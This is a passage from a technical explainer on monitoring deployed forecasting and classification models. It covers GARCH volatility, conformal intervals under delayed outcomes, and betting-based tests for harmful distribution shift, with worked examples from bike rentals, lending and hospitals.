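Neither approach corrects a biased forecast. In the earlier fare-cut example, with a bias of 2 and a noise variance of 1, quantile tracking would widen the 80% margin to about 2.84, and a GARCH model refitted entirely to the new errors would give about 2.87. With the bias removed, a margin of 1.28 would be enough. Coverage would be close to 80% in both cases, so an operator who monitored only coverage could miss the bias. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) mentions a version of adaptive conformal inference that estimates the bias and re-centres the intervals, but nobody had evaluated it on foundation models.

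Several methods combine GARCH with conformal prediction. *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (2025) models the errors with GARCH plus a term for correlation between successive errors, then uses that model to adjust the errors before building the interval. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) divides each past score by the volatility forecast for its day, finds the required quantile of the scaled scores, and multiplies it by today's volatility forecast. If 80% of the bike company's scaled scores are below 1.5 and today's volatility forecast is 1,170 rentals, the margin is 1,755 rentals. This avoids assuming a particular error distribution, although the GARCH forecast still has to be roughly right.

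An operator can also let the miss rate adapt, as Gibbs and Candès did with their stock forecasts. GARCH then tracks the day-to-day changes in volatility, and the counter corrects for GARCH's errors. The long-run guarantee holds even if the GARCH model is wrong, because the proof does not depend on how the operator calculates the score.

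## What happens when outcomes arrive late

GARCH and adaptive conformal inference both use the latest error to set the next interval, but many operators wait weeks or years to find out whether a prediction was right.

### How long operators wait

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. The first four rows below give the typical wait for outcomes for each system. The last two rows give general figures for payments and lending from *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026).

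| What the system predicts | Wait for the outcome |
|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 3–14 days |
| Adverse outcome within 30 days, from a scan | 7–30 days |
| Diagnosis in a specialist clinic | 2–8 weeks |
| Payment fraud | 30–180 days |
| Loan default | 12–36 months |

The wait depends partly on what counts as an outcome. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that a card company can assume a payment was genuine if the customer hasn't reported it within several days. Customers can still dispute it later, but *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out that card issuers set a deadline for disputes, which limits the delay.

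Delays can also vary widely within one system. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020) measured the time between clicks on online ads and the resulting conversions, such as purchases. In data from the advertising company Criteo, 30% of conversions came within an hour, half took more than a day and 13% took more than two weeks.

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the system gets worse. For the sepsis model, Kopanitsa tracked the calibration slope, which is 1 when the predicted risks are spread correctly and lower when the high ones are too high and the low ones too low. The slope fell from 0.99 before deployment to 0.86 in the first six months and 0.69 after that. Kopanitsa lists late outcomes among three recurring ways monitoring failed, but a two-week wait for outcomes would have delayed discovering this decline by only about two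 weeks. Late outcomes are a much bigger problem when errors come in bursts that end before the outcomes arrive.

### Memory length

Because the gap between a GARCH variance forecast and its long-run level shrinks by the factor a + b at each step, the share left after k steps is (a + b)^k. One can also write this as e^(−k/L), where

L = −1/ln(a + b).

L is the *memory length*, the number of steps the gap takes to shrink to 1/e, or about 37%, of its starting size. The half-life is 0.69 times as long.

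| Persistence a + b | Memory length L | Share left after 10 steps | Share left after 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 90% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 19.5 | 60% | 13% |
| 0.90 | 9.5 | 35% | 1% |
| 0.50 | 1.4 | 0.1% | almost none |

The *feedback delay* τ is the number of steps between making a prediction and observing its outcome. It can arise because the forecast is for τ steps ahead, or because today's case takes τ steps to resolve. In both cases, the newest available error is τ steps before the one the operator wants to predict, and only a share e^(−τ/L) of its information about volatility remains. The *delay-to-memory ratio* τ/L is therefore more informative than the delay alone. A delay of 10 days is short if the persistence is 0.99 and very long if it is 0.50.

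The ratio is only as reliable as the estimate of persistence. An estimate of 0.97 gives a memory length of 33 steps, while 0.99 gives about 100. A structural break in the record also pushes the estimate towards 1, so an operator who overlooks one may keep relying on old errors long after they have stopped being informative.

### A miss counter with a delay

Lama El Halabi and Adam Brandt studied this problem in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, published in September 2026. With a delay, the update rule of adaptive conformal inference becomes

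α_(t+τ) = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where α_t is the level used for the outcome at step t, and err_t and γ mean the same as before.

This amounts to τ separate counters used in rotation. If τ is 5, the first outcome changes α_6, which changes α_11, and so on, while α_2 starts a separate chain. For a company that forecasts seven days ahead, a miss on a Monday changes the counter for the next Monday and no other day. The margins for all the counters come from the same moving window of past errors, so a run of large errors still widens every interval once it enters the window.

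Each counter on its own follows the undelayed rule, so the long-run guarantee of Gibbs and Candès applies to it. El Halabi and Brandt add the τ guarantees together. If every counter starts at α_1, the gap between the miss rate and its target after T steps is at most

τ × (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ)/(Tγ),

which is τ times the undelayed limit. With a starting level of 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the limit after 1,000 steps was 18 percentage points without extra delay. With τ = 5 it is about 90 points, which rules out nothing when the target is 10%. Lowering it to one point takes 90,500 steps.

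They also derive a limit on how far the miss rate strays at a single step, assuming conditions vary in a stable way over the long run. The limit depends on D, the average distance the ideal level moves during the delay, and is smallest when the step size γ is √(2D). If D is 0.005, for example, the best γ is 0.1. On this reasoning, an operator should take larger steps if a longer delay gives conditions more time to change.

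### Simulated errors with a known memory

To study the effects of delay, El Halabi and Brandt simulated series of errors without a forecaster. Most runs had 7,000 steps, a target miss rate of 10% and delays from 1 to 40 steps. They averaged each result over ten runs.

Their main measure was the *interval score*, which combines an interval's width with a penalty for misses:

width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside.

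A lower score is better. With α = 10%, each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 20 to the score. An interval of ±1.645 has a width of 3.29, so it scores 3.29 if the outcome is 1 and about 10.4 if the outcome is 2. Because the width counts toward the score, an operator can't get a good score just by making the intervals very wide.

If the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the best possible average score is about 4.13. The delayed rule scored about 4.15 with the smallest step size, and the delay made no difference because past errors don't help predict the next one in this case. Larger steps only made the intervals less steady, and the score rose to 4.43 at γ = 0.128.

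Delay mattered most when errors were correlated, so that a forecast that was too high today would probably be too high tomorrow. With strong correlation and a delay of one step, the score was as low as 2.3, although coverage in that range was only 83 to 86%. Most of the advantage was gone once the delay reached the memory length. Series with the same delay-to-memory ratio had similar scores, and sorting the results by this ratio instead of the raw delay reduced the scatter by about 79%. The best step size also fell sharply near a ratio of 1, which is the opposite of what √(2D) suggests. That formula limits errors in coverage, while the simulations mainly reward a low interval score.

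For GARCH errors, the ratio reduced the scatter by 46%. El Halabi and Brandt fixed a at 0.10, varied b, and kept the long-run variance at 1. At a persistence of 0.99, the score rose 19%, from 3.86 with a delay of one step to 4.59 with a delay of 40 steps. At persistences of 0.50 and 0.90, delay changed the score only slightly.

At a persistence of 0.99, the score passed 4.15 at a delay of between 5 and 10 steps, which is at most a tenth of the memory length. This doesn't show that adapting had already become useless, because GARCH errors this persistent have much heavier tails than normal errors, and heavy tails raise the score of any interval. For a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same variance, even the ideal fixed interval scores about 4.48. The increase from 3.86 to 4.59 is more informative because it compares errors from the same process.

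### Scaling by today's volatility or the target day's

An operator who divides past errors by their volatility must multiply the resulting margin by a new standard deviation, and when outcomes arrive late, it matters which day's standard deviation they use. El Halabi and Brandt compared unscaled errors with two versions of this method. The *current-scale* version uses the standard deviation on the day of the forecast, σ_t, and the *target-scale* version uses the standard deviation on the day of the outcome, σ_(t+τ). Both use the true values from the simulation, although nobody could know σ_(t+τ) in advance.

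Current-scale intervals generally scored better than unscaled ones when the delay was shorter than the memory length, especially at high persistence. They scored worse once the delay was about equal to the memory length or longer. At a persistence of 0.99, they already scored worse with a delay of 100 steps, and the gap was larger with 300. Target-scale intervals always scored better than unscaled ones, and at 300 steps their score was about 20% lower, where lower is better. The harm therefore came from using an out-of-date standard deviation, not from scaling itself.

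A short calculation gives a similar crossover. Let S be the variance of σ²_t around its long-run average, and let ρ = e^(−τ/L) be the correlation between today's σ² and the one τ steps later. There are three obvious guesses for the later value:

- The long-run average has a mean squared error of S.
- Today's value has a mean squared error of 2(1 − ρ)S, which is more than S once ρ falls below one half, at 0.69 memory lengths.
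- A GARCH forecast for the target day has a mean squared error of (1 − ρ²)S, which is never more than S.

The formulas are only a rough guide at a persistence of 0.99, because they require S to be finite and at that persistence it is not. They still suggest replacing today's estimate with the GARCH forecast for the target day. In the earlier worked example, if today's variance is 2.5 and the long-run level is 1, the forecast one memory length ahead is 1.55. An interval based on today's variance would then be 27% too wide on average. After a quiet spell, it would be too narrow. El Halabi and Brandt expect better forecasts of σ_(t+τ) to recover part of the target-scale gain, but they did not test any. At a ratio of 3, a GARCH forecast could recover very little of that gain, because only 5% of the information is left.

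In nearly every GARCH simulation, current-scale intervals reduced the worst gap between actual and target coverage over any 100 consecutive forecasts, even at delays where their interval score was no longer better. An operator who mainly wants to avoid long runs of misses might therefore still choose them.

El Halabi and Brandt also simulated errors that switch between two regimes. If the chance of switching is 1% per step in either direction, the memory length is 49.5 steps, and there is a 28% chance of being in a different regime after a delay of 40 steps. The penalty for being in the wrong regime was largest when switches were rare, because the window of recent errors then came mostly from the old regime.

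### Sudden shifts

A permanent change has no memory length, so El Halabi and Brandt simulated sudden shifts separately. After 800 steps of normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, either the mean moved by 0.5 to 4 or the standard deviation rose to between 1.5 and 8. The old conditions returned 800 steps later.

Coverage fell further with larger shifts and longer delays. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because the operator issues the intervals for the first τ outcomes after a shift before seeing any new errors. If those intervals are still ±1.645, they cover about 1% of outcomes after a mean shift of 4, and 16% after the standard deviation rises to 8. With the mean shift of 4, coverage over the last 100 forecasts drops to about 54% before any correction can start if the delay is 40, and to about 86% if the delay is 5.

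They measured recovery as the number of steps from when coverage over the last 100 forecasts first fell below 89% until it returned to that level. The table shows some results for a window of 250 past errors.

| Shift | τ = 1 | τ = 5 | τ = 20 | τ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean moves by 1 | 99 | 151 | 192 | 178 |
| Mean moves by 4 | 102 | 131 | 119 | 114 |
| Standard deviation rises to 2 | 136 | 162 | 195 | 223 |
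| Standard deviation rises to 8 | 132 | 165 | 155 | 143 |

These recovery times are a poor guide to how much harm a delay causes. A longer delay clearly slowed recovery when the standard deviation doubled, but after the largest shifts recovery was faster with a 40-step delay than with a 5-step delay. El Halabi and Brandt chose the best step size separately for each delay, and the longest delays had larger step sizes, so the correction was stronger once it began. Recovery time also doesn't reflect how far coverage fell. Even an almost immediate repair can take about 100 steps to register, because a run of misses stays in the 100-forecast average until the average has moved past it.

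Shortening the window from 250 errors to 100 sped up recovery from mean shifts in 24 of 28 comparisons. For shifts in the standard deviation, recovery was faster with the longer window in 27 of 35, probably because the method had selected larger steps for it. After a mean shift, the intervals became much wider, then narrowed as they moved to the new centre. They can move because the method keeps the signs of past errors and sets each end separately, unlike the corrections that only widened the bike company's intervals after the fare cut.

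### From simulations to real delays

These simulations probably make the methods look better than they would in real use. The scaled versions used the true volatility, whereas an operator has to estimate it from errors that arrive late. El Halabi and Brandt also picked each step size after seeing the scores. They used no real data, and every outcome arrived after exactly τ steps.

Market data support the point that volatility is hard to forecast far ahead. *Horizon Problems and Extreme Events in Financial Risk Management* (Christoffersen, Diebold and Schuermann, 1998) combined 6,327 daily returns on an American share index into returns over periods of 1 to 20 trading days. For each length, it tested whether returns outside a fixed range of two standard deviations clustered in time. The clustering was clear for periods of up to a week, uncertain at two to three weeks, and undetectable beyond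 that. The 20-day test had only about 316 periods, so it could have missed weak clustering. *How Relevant is Volatility Forecasting for Financial Risk Management?* (Christoffersen and Diebold) also found that forecastability fades quickly, using a method that does not assume a GARCH model.

Christoffersen and colleagues also criticised a shortcut that resembles current-scale intervals. Banks often estimated volatility over a longer period by multiplying a one-day standard deviation by the square root of the number of days. When returns follow a GARCH process, this is right on average but exaggerates the swings in volatility, because it treats today's volatility as if it would last the whole period.

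Irregular delays cause a different problem because the outcomes that arrive first may be unrepresentative. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) distinguishes constant delays, random delays and labels that never arrive. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) explains that advertisers cannot tell a conversion that has not happened yet from one that never will. An advertiser that counted every click without a conversion after two weeks as a failure would miss 13% of the conversions in the Criteo data.

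### A lender with a 90-day wait

Suppose a lender makes 200 short-term loans a day and learns after 90 days which of them defaulted. Each day it compares the predicted number of defaults with the actual number for the loans it made 90 days earlier. The prediction errors cluster, perhaps because of waves of fraudulent applications, and their volatility has a memory length of 20 days. The delay is 4.5 times the memory length, so about 1% of the information is left.

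If the variance of the errors was three times its long-run level for loans made 90 days ago, the forecast for today's loans is only 2% above that level, so GARCH is no better than a constant forecast. It would be worse than a constant if the lender fed the late errors into the recursion as though they were yesterday's, because the model would forecast high variance from a burst that had probably ended weeks before.

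The lender can still detect a lasting change. Suppose the model predicts that 3% of borrowers will default, and the true rate rises to 4.5%. Loans made after the change have no outcomes for the first 90 days. Ten days later, the lender has outcomes for 2,000 of them, with about 90 defaults instead of the expected 60. If defaults are independent, chance alone would move that count by about 8, so the problem is clear by day 100. By then the lender has made 20,000 loans under the new conditions, and about 300 more of them than predicted will default. A more powerful test could detect the change at most a few days sooner.

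Tracking an earlier outcome would save much more time. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests that a hospital with a model for 30-day survival could also check how well it predicts 5-day survival, as a "canary". The lender could similarly track who misses a first payment after 30 days. That lowers the delay-to-memory ratio to 1.5 and leaves 22% of the information about volatility instead of 1%. It could also reveal the lasting change about two months sooner, if the additional defaulters miss their first payment.

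Counting every loan that has no outcome yet as good makes the newest loans look safest. Leaving these loans out can make the newest loans look riskiest if the lender records defaults as soon as they happen but repayments only at the end of the loan. The simplest fix is to compare only groups of loans that have reached the same age.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) proposes an interim estimate that counts each pending case according to the model's own predicted probabilities. A loan with a predicted risk of 3% counts as 0.03 of a default until the real outcome replaces it. The estimate's error depends on how well calibrated those probabilities are, which is often what the operator wants to check. In the lender's case, 1,000 pending loans would count as 30 defaults when the true figure is 45. In tests on real data,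 the method in some settings recovered the model's true recall (the share of positive cases it caught), but it only partly corrected other measures, such as precision.

Late outcomes also slow the repair of an unreliable model. In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that a model's accuracy fell considerably when the labels it learned from arrived after a long delay. They recovered the accuracy of a model trained without delay by choosing the older labelled examples that most resembled the newest unlabelled ones. When the lender retrains its model, it could try giving more weight to past borrowers who resemble its current applicants.

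Some outcomes never arrive, often because of the model itself. When a lender refuses applicants on its model's advice, it never learns whether they would have repaid. In a hospital, a correct alert may look like a false alarm because it led staff to treat the patient in time. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* identifies withholding predictions for a random group of patients as the cleanest statistical remedy, but questions whether this is ethical. A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants its model would refuse, and accept the extra defaults as the cost of the information.

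## Tests that detect harmful shift with few or no labels

A lender that collects a small random sample of outcomes still has to decide when a run of bad ones is strong enough evidence to stop using its model. A GARCH model doesn't provide a rule for this decision, because its forecast rises after every large error, whether or not anything has changed. A test gives a yes-or-no answer with a limit on false alarms. Horváth and colleagues' monitor for changed GARCH coefficients and the exceedance tests for banks both do this. Newer tests don't require a GARCH equation or a normal distribution, and some work with very few *labels* (true outcomes).

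An ordinary test repeated every day soon produces a false alarm, and so would the weekly tests of GARCH coefficients. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) shows this with simulated coin flips and a standard 90% lower bound on the chance of heads. On any single check, the bound was wrong about 10% of the time, as expected. But recalculating it as new flips arrived soon pushed the share of runs with at least one error above 10%. Dividing the 10% allowance among all the checks keeps the overall chance of an error within 10%, but each check then needs much stronger evidence, so detection is slower.

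### Betting that something has changed

A better solution is to treat the test as a gambling game. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each new observation, bets that the data have changed. The rules make the game fair if nothing has changed, so the gambler's expected wealth after each bet equals their wealth before it. If their wealth grows very large, the data have probably changed.

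The false-alarm limit follows from the fairness of the game. Let q be the probability that the gambler ever reaches 100 when nothing has changed. A gambler who stops on reaching 100 would finish with at least 100 × q on average. A fair game can't raise average wealth above the starting 1, so q is at most 1%. More generally, by Ville's inequality, an alarm at a wealth of 1/δ has a false-alarm probability of at most δ, however long the monitoring lasts.

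*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) describes a particularly simple betting test for robots. A neural network receives two recordings, one from before deployment and one new, and guesses which is newer. If conditions haven't changed, the guess is right half the time, however good the network is. A right guess multiplies the test's wealth by 1.46 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.54, so without a change in conditions the wealth stays the same on average. The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 100.

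| Guesses so far | Wealth if about 80% are right | Wealth if 50% are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 36.5 | 0.09 |
| 26 | 131 | 0.04 |

The alarm would come after 13 right guesses in a row. The size of the stake also matters, because with these multipliers the wealth tends to shrink if the network is right less than 62% of the time. A network that is right 60% of the time would therefore probably never raise the alarm. Multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 would work better for that network, but it would still need about 230 guesses.

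A long period without change also slows detection, because the gambler loses money during it. After 100 guesses, half of them right, the wealth is about six millionths. A network that then became right 80% of the time would need another 92 guesses to reach 100, instead of 26. The *Shiryaev–Roberts* procedure avoids this by starting a new gambler with a wealth of 1 at every step and adding up all the gamblers' wealth. It gives a weaker guarantee, which is that if nothing has changed, the average number of steps to a false alarm is at least the threshold. A threshold of 100 would allow a false alarm about every 100 steps, so monitors of this kind use much higher ones.

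### Comparing the error rate with a benchmark

A change in the data can leave a model's accuracy unchanged or even improve it. Podkopaev and Ramdas call a shift *harmful* only if it raises the model's average loss by more than a tolerance the operator chooses, and *benign* otherwise. The loss can be any measure with an upper limit, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Squared errors have no such limit, so the bike company would instead monitor whether each count fell outside its interval.

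Their method compares an upper bound on the average loss before deployment, calculated from a labelled sample, with a lower bound on the average loss since deployment. The lower bound is recalculated after every outcome and is valid at all times at once. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. In their simulations, a sample of 1,000 labelled cases put the upper bound about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm then goes off only when the lower bound is more than about 7.5 points above that rate.

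In tests by Podkopaev and Ramdas, how severe a shift looked was a poor guide to how much harm it did. When they distorted pictures of handwritten digits, moving the digit slightly seemed the mildest change to the human eye but reduced the network's accuracy the most. When they added three levels of fog to photographs, only the thickest consistently reduced coverage by more than the tolerated 5 points. A monitor that raised an alarm at any fog would often have interrupted a system that was working well enough.

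The main weakness is that the average includes every outcome since deployment. Suppose an interval's miss rate is 20% for 1,000 days and then jumps to 30%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the average takes another 1,000 days to reach the limit of 25%, even if the monitor measures it perfectly. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a separate test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of them does. This again limits the average frequency of false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one.

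### WATCH: adjusting for mild changes in the inputs

*Conformal test martingales* detect change faster by using the size of each error. Each new error gets a *p-value*, roughly the share of earlier errors that are at least as large. If the errors are exchangeable, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A gambler who expects larger errors can place bets that multiply their wealth by 1.5 − p for each p-value p, which is 1.48 when p is 0.02 and 0.6 when p is 0.9.

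These tests detect any departure from exchangeability, harmful or not. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, the wealth behaved much the same under a slow benign drift as under a slow harmful one. The tests did not detect a harmful shift present from the first day, because the shifted data were exchangeable with one another. Podkopaev and Ramdas also warn that the wealth can fall again after a shift, as data from the new conditions come to make up most of the record.

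*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) changed the test so that it tolerates mild covariate shift. WATCH starts with a labelled sample collected before deployment, so that it can compare the first days with something. It then runs two bets at once. One uses only the inputs, and the other uses the model's errors, so only the second needs outcomes. When the bet on the inputs detects a change, WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones and uses it to give more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones.

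Suppose the bike company's record covers 80 dry days and 20 rainy ones, and 8 of the dry days and 12 of the rainy ones had larger errors than today. Without weights, the p-value is about 0.20. If 60% of days are now rainy, the weighted p-value is 0.4 × 8/80 + 0.6 × 12/20 = 0.40. Today's error is unremarkable for such a wet season, so the gambler gains much less from it.

Comparing the two bets suggests what kind of shift has occurred. If only the inputs have changed, as in a wet autumn that the model handles well, WATCH adapts and raises no alarm. If both bets detect a change, the new inputs are probably too unfamiliar for the weights to correct for them. If only the errors have changed, as after the fare cut, the cause is probably a concept shift.

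Prinster and colleagues tested a benign shift on an American survey of medical spending, where the mix of people changed after the first 500 of 3,000 cases. Coverage stayed above its 90% target, so no alarm was needed, but the unweighted test raised one and WATCH did not. On brightened photographs, WATCH did not react to the mildest corruption, reacted to a stronger one without raising an alarm, and raised an alarm at the strongest. These results are averages over repeated runs, so some runs may have ended in a false alarm.

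For concept shifts, they compared the detection delay with that of Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which they applied to whether outcomes fell outside prediction intervals. The table gives the average number of outcomes between the change and the alarm. In the two middle columns, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%. In the last two, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20,000 steps.

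| Data | WATCH, strict limit | Tracking misses, strict limit | WATCH, average limit | Tracking misses, average limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detected the change three to five times as fast under the strict limit, but under the looser one its advantage nearly disappeared on two of the three datasets. The unweighted test was about as fast as WATCH throughout, so the weights reduce unnecessary alarms rather than speed up detection. Even the fastest detection required more than 100 outcomes after the change, which would take over three months for a company that makes one forecast a day.

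### Volatility clustering can set off the alarm

WATCH's guarantee requires accurate weights and *bag sufficiency*, which means that the next observation may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added this second condition in a later revision, after they reviewed the theory with the AI model Claude Opus 5 and found a gap in the original proof.

A GARCH process violates the condition because its forecast variance depends on the order of past errors. With the coefficients from the earlier worked example and a starting variance of 1, errors of 4, 1 and 1, in that order, give a forecast variance of 2.08 for the next day. The order 1, 1 and 4 gives 2.5. The process is stationary and its rules never change, but its errors are not exchangeable, so the 1% limit on false alarms no longer applies.

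An ordinary turbulent spell can therefore look like a lasting change. If the errors are normally distributed and their standard deviation doubles, betting 1.5 − p typically increases the wealth by about 16% a day, so it grows from 1 to 100 in a month. If the standard deviation rises by half, this growth takes two months. The bike company's summer errors have a standard deviation about 1.9 times as large as those in other months. A test that began on 1 June and compared each error with those from the spring would typically raise an alarm in early July every year.

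WATCH's weights can prevent this if the inputs explain the turbulence and the record includes similar periods. The company's model's inputs include the date and the weather, so WATCH could give past summers more weight in July. But if the inputs don't explain a burst of large errors, the weights can't help. WATCH would classify an ordinary burst as a concept shift because the errors changed and the inputs didn't.

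GARCH can remove this cause of false alarms if the operator bets on the standardised residuals instead of the raw errors. If the GARCH model is right, these residuals are independent draws from a single distribution, so they are exchangeable and the limit on false alarms applies again. In practice the limit holds only approximately, because the model's coefficients are estimates.

But dividing by the GARCH forecast can also hide a lasting rise in error. In the earlier example where the noise variance rose permanently from 1 to 4, the GARCH forecast rose to 3. The raw errors were twice as large as before, while the standardised residuals had a standard deviation of only about 1.15. A bet of 1.5 − p on the raw errors would reach 100 in about a month, but on the standardised residuals it would hardly grow. Halving the stake suits a weak signal better, but the bet would still typically take more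 than a year to reach 100. Refitting the GARCH model to the new errors would remove the signal entirely.

An operator who bets on standardised residuals should also compare the average loss with a fixed benchmark, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do, because the GARCH forecast does not affect that comparison. The tolerance has to allow for ordinary bad seasons. Their guarantee also assumes independent observations, but misses during one heatwave are not independent, so ten of them are weaker evidence of a lasting change than ten spread over the year.

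### A few labels and a second model

Many operators can check only a small share of their system's outputs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines a few true labels with many from a second model. It keeps Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule but estimates the error rate more precisely.

Suppose a company uses a second language model as a judge to monitor a deployed model that answers questions. The two models disagree on 10% of the unlabelled questions. They disagree on 12% of the labelled questions, but the deployed model is wrong on 25% of them, so the disagreement rate understates the error rate by 13 points. The corrected estimate of the error rate is 10% + 13% = 23%.

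This estimate is right on average however poor the judge is, because the labelled questions reveal the judge's bias. A better judge makes it less noisy. With 15 unlabelled questions for every labelled one, the numbers used in the experiments, the variance of the best estimate is

1 − r² × 15/16

times that of an estimate from the labels alone, where r is the correlation between the errors according to the judge and the true errors. A correlation of 0.5 lowers the variance by 23%, which is equivalent to about 30% more labels. A correlation of 0.8 lowers it by 60%. The method estimates from recent data how much to rely on the judge, and relies on it less if the correlation is weak.

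In the language-model experiment, harder questions began to arrive at step 200, and the average error rate since the start passed the permitted level at step 280. With labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530. The table shows the average step at which the alarm came with different judges.

| Judge | Fixed reliance on the judge | Adjusted reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
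| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

The weakest judge hardly helped when the method relied on it fully. The strongest judge cut the delay after step 280 from about 250 steps to 170, and so reduced the number of labels needed by about 80. Today's best models would be considerably better judges than any of these, so the reductions could now be larger.

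In an experiment with increasingly noisy photographs, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method that used only labels raised one at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

When the language-model monitor ran without a harmful shift, the share of runs with a false alarm stayed below the 15% target. The experiments generally allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, far more than the 1% in the WATCH comparison. A stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

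The guarantee requires at least one true label at every step, from a case drawn at random from the same population as the unlabelled cases. Labels from whichever cases resolve first don't meet this requirement because they may be unrepresentative. The lender with a 90-day wait could use the method on today's loans only if an expert immediately reviewed a random sample of them and the lender treated the expert's judgements as true labels.

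### Estimating errors without any labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) removes labels from the monitoring stage entirely by training a second model to predict the size of the deployed model's error from the inputs. This can be easier than the original task, because the second model only has to recognise the kinds of case in which the deployed model does badly.

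The method doesn't need accurate predictions of the error. It uses labelled data from before deployment to set one threshold for a large actual error and another for a large predicted error, and it flags cases whose predicted error is above the second threshold. It chooses the thresholds to catch as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags to at most 20% of all flags. After deployment, it counts the flagged cases, allows for the earlier share of false flags, and raises an alarm if large errors seem to have become more common.

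The second models explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. Even so, in tests on four datasets, the monitor detected 83% of the shifts that the same test would have detected with the true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors directly detected only 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained income classifiers on 2014 census data from one American state at a time and applied them to the other states and to later years. Their monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The alarms came on average about 430 cases after the shift. An operator could take an alarm from this monitor seriously, but couldn't assume the classifier was still reliable just because there had been no alarm.

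The false-alarm guarantee assumes that cases with a small error but a large predicted error are no more common after deployment than before. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their tests, but an operator without labels can't check it for their own system. Even when the assumption holds, it doesn't limit how often the monitor misses harmful shifts.

### The shift that inputs cannot reveal

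This monitor would not detect the fare cut, which leaves the date and the weather unchanged. More generally, a pure concept shift doesn't change the distribution of the inputs, the deployed model's predictions or anything else calculated from the inputs, so a test that uses only these quantities raises an alarm just as often with the shift as without it.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* illustrates this with 1.37 million loans made over 11 years. It tracks four measures: one of the inputs, one of the model's scores, and two of the model's confidence. When the experimenter changed the inputs, the measures moved, some of them by a large amount. When he changed only the outcomes, none of the four moved at all in any period. This was certain in advance because none of them depends on the outcomes, but it is a useful warning to anyone who relies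 on such measures.

Tests on inputs also flag harmless changes, because with enough data almost any difference becomes statistically significant. The paper on loans cites a study of deployed supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues, in which every test for a change in the data was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

Input tests are still worth running because they can warn before accuracy falls. Luo and colleagues compare a gradual shift to a bolt that slowly loosens but holds until it falls out. A performance monitor would detect nothing until then. In simulations of an aircraft using a camera to steer along a runway, their test detected gradually worsening conditions up to 11 times as fast as an earlier method, and before the system failed.

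With further assumptions, a test can detect some changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes without labels. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes label shift, under which flu, for example, may become more common but still produces the same symptoms. A test could then infer the increase from the symptoms alone. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that such assumptions are often unrealistic, since a virus can mutate and cause different symptoms in the same season.

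With labels from each period, an operator can test for concept shift directly. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Model-X Change-Point Detection of Conditional Distribution*, use the fact that if the relation hasn't changed, the date of a case says nothing about its outcome once the inputs are known. Their method has three steps:

1. For every possible date of change, fit one model to the cases before it and another to the cases after it. Record the largest difference between the two.
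2. Give each case a new random date, chosen according to how common its inputs were in each period, and repeat the calculation. Do this many times.
3. If the difference with the real dates is larger than almost all of those with random dates, conclude that the relation changed.

The random dates preserve any change in the mix of inputs, so a covariate shift alone doesn't produce a positive result. Unlabelled cases help estimate how common each kind of input was in each period. But the method examines a completed record, so it is more useful for finding when a model went wrong than for raising an alarm.

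### Monitoring text, and an AI scribe

Text can change in so many ways that an operator can hardly decide in advance what to measure. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) lets the gambler choose a new measure at every step. The game stays approximately fair as long as the gambler chooses before seeing the next text.

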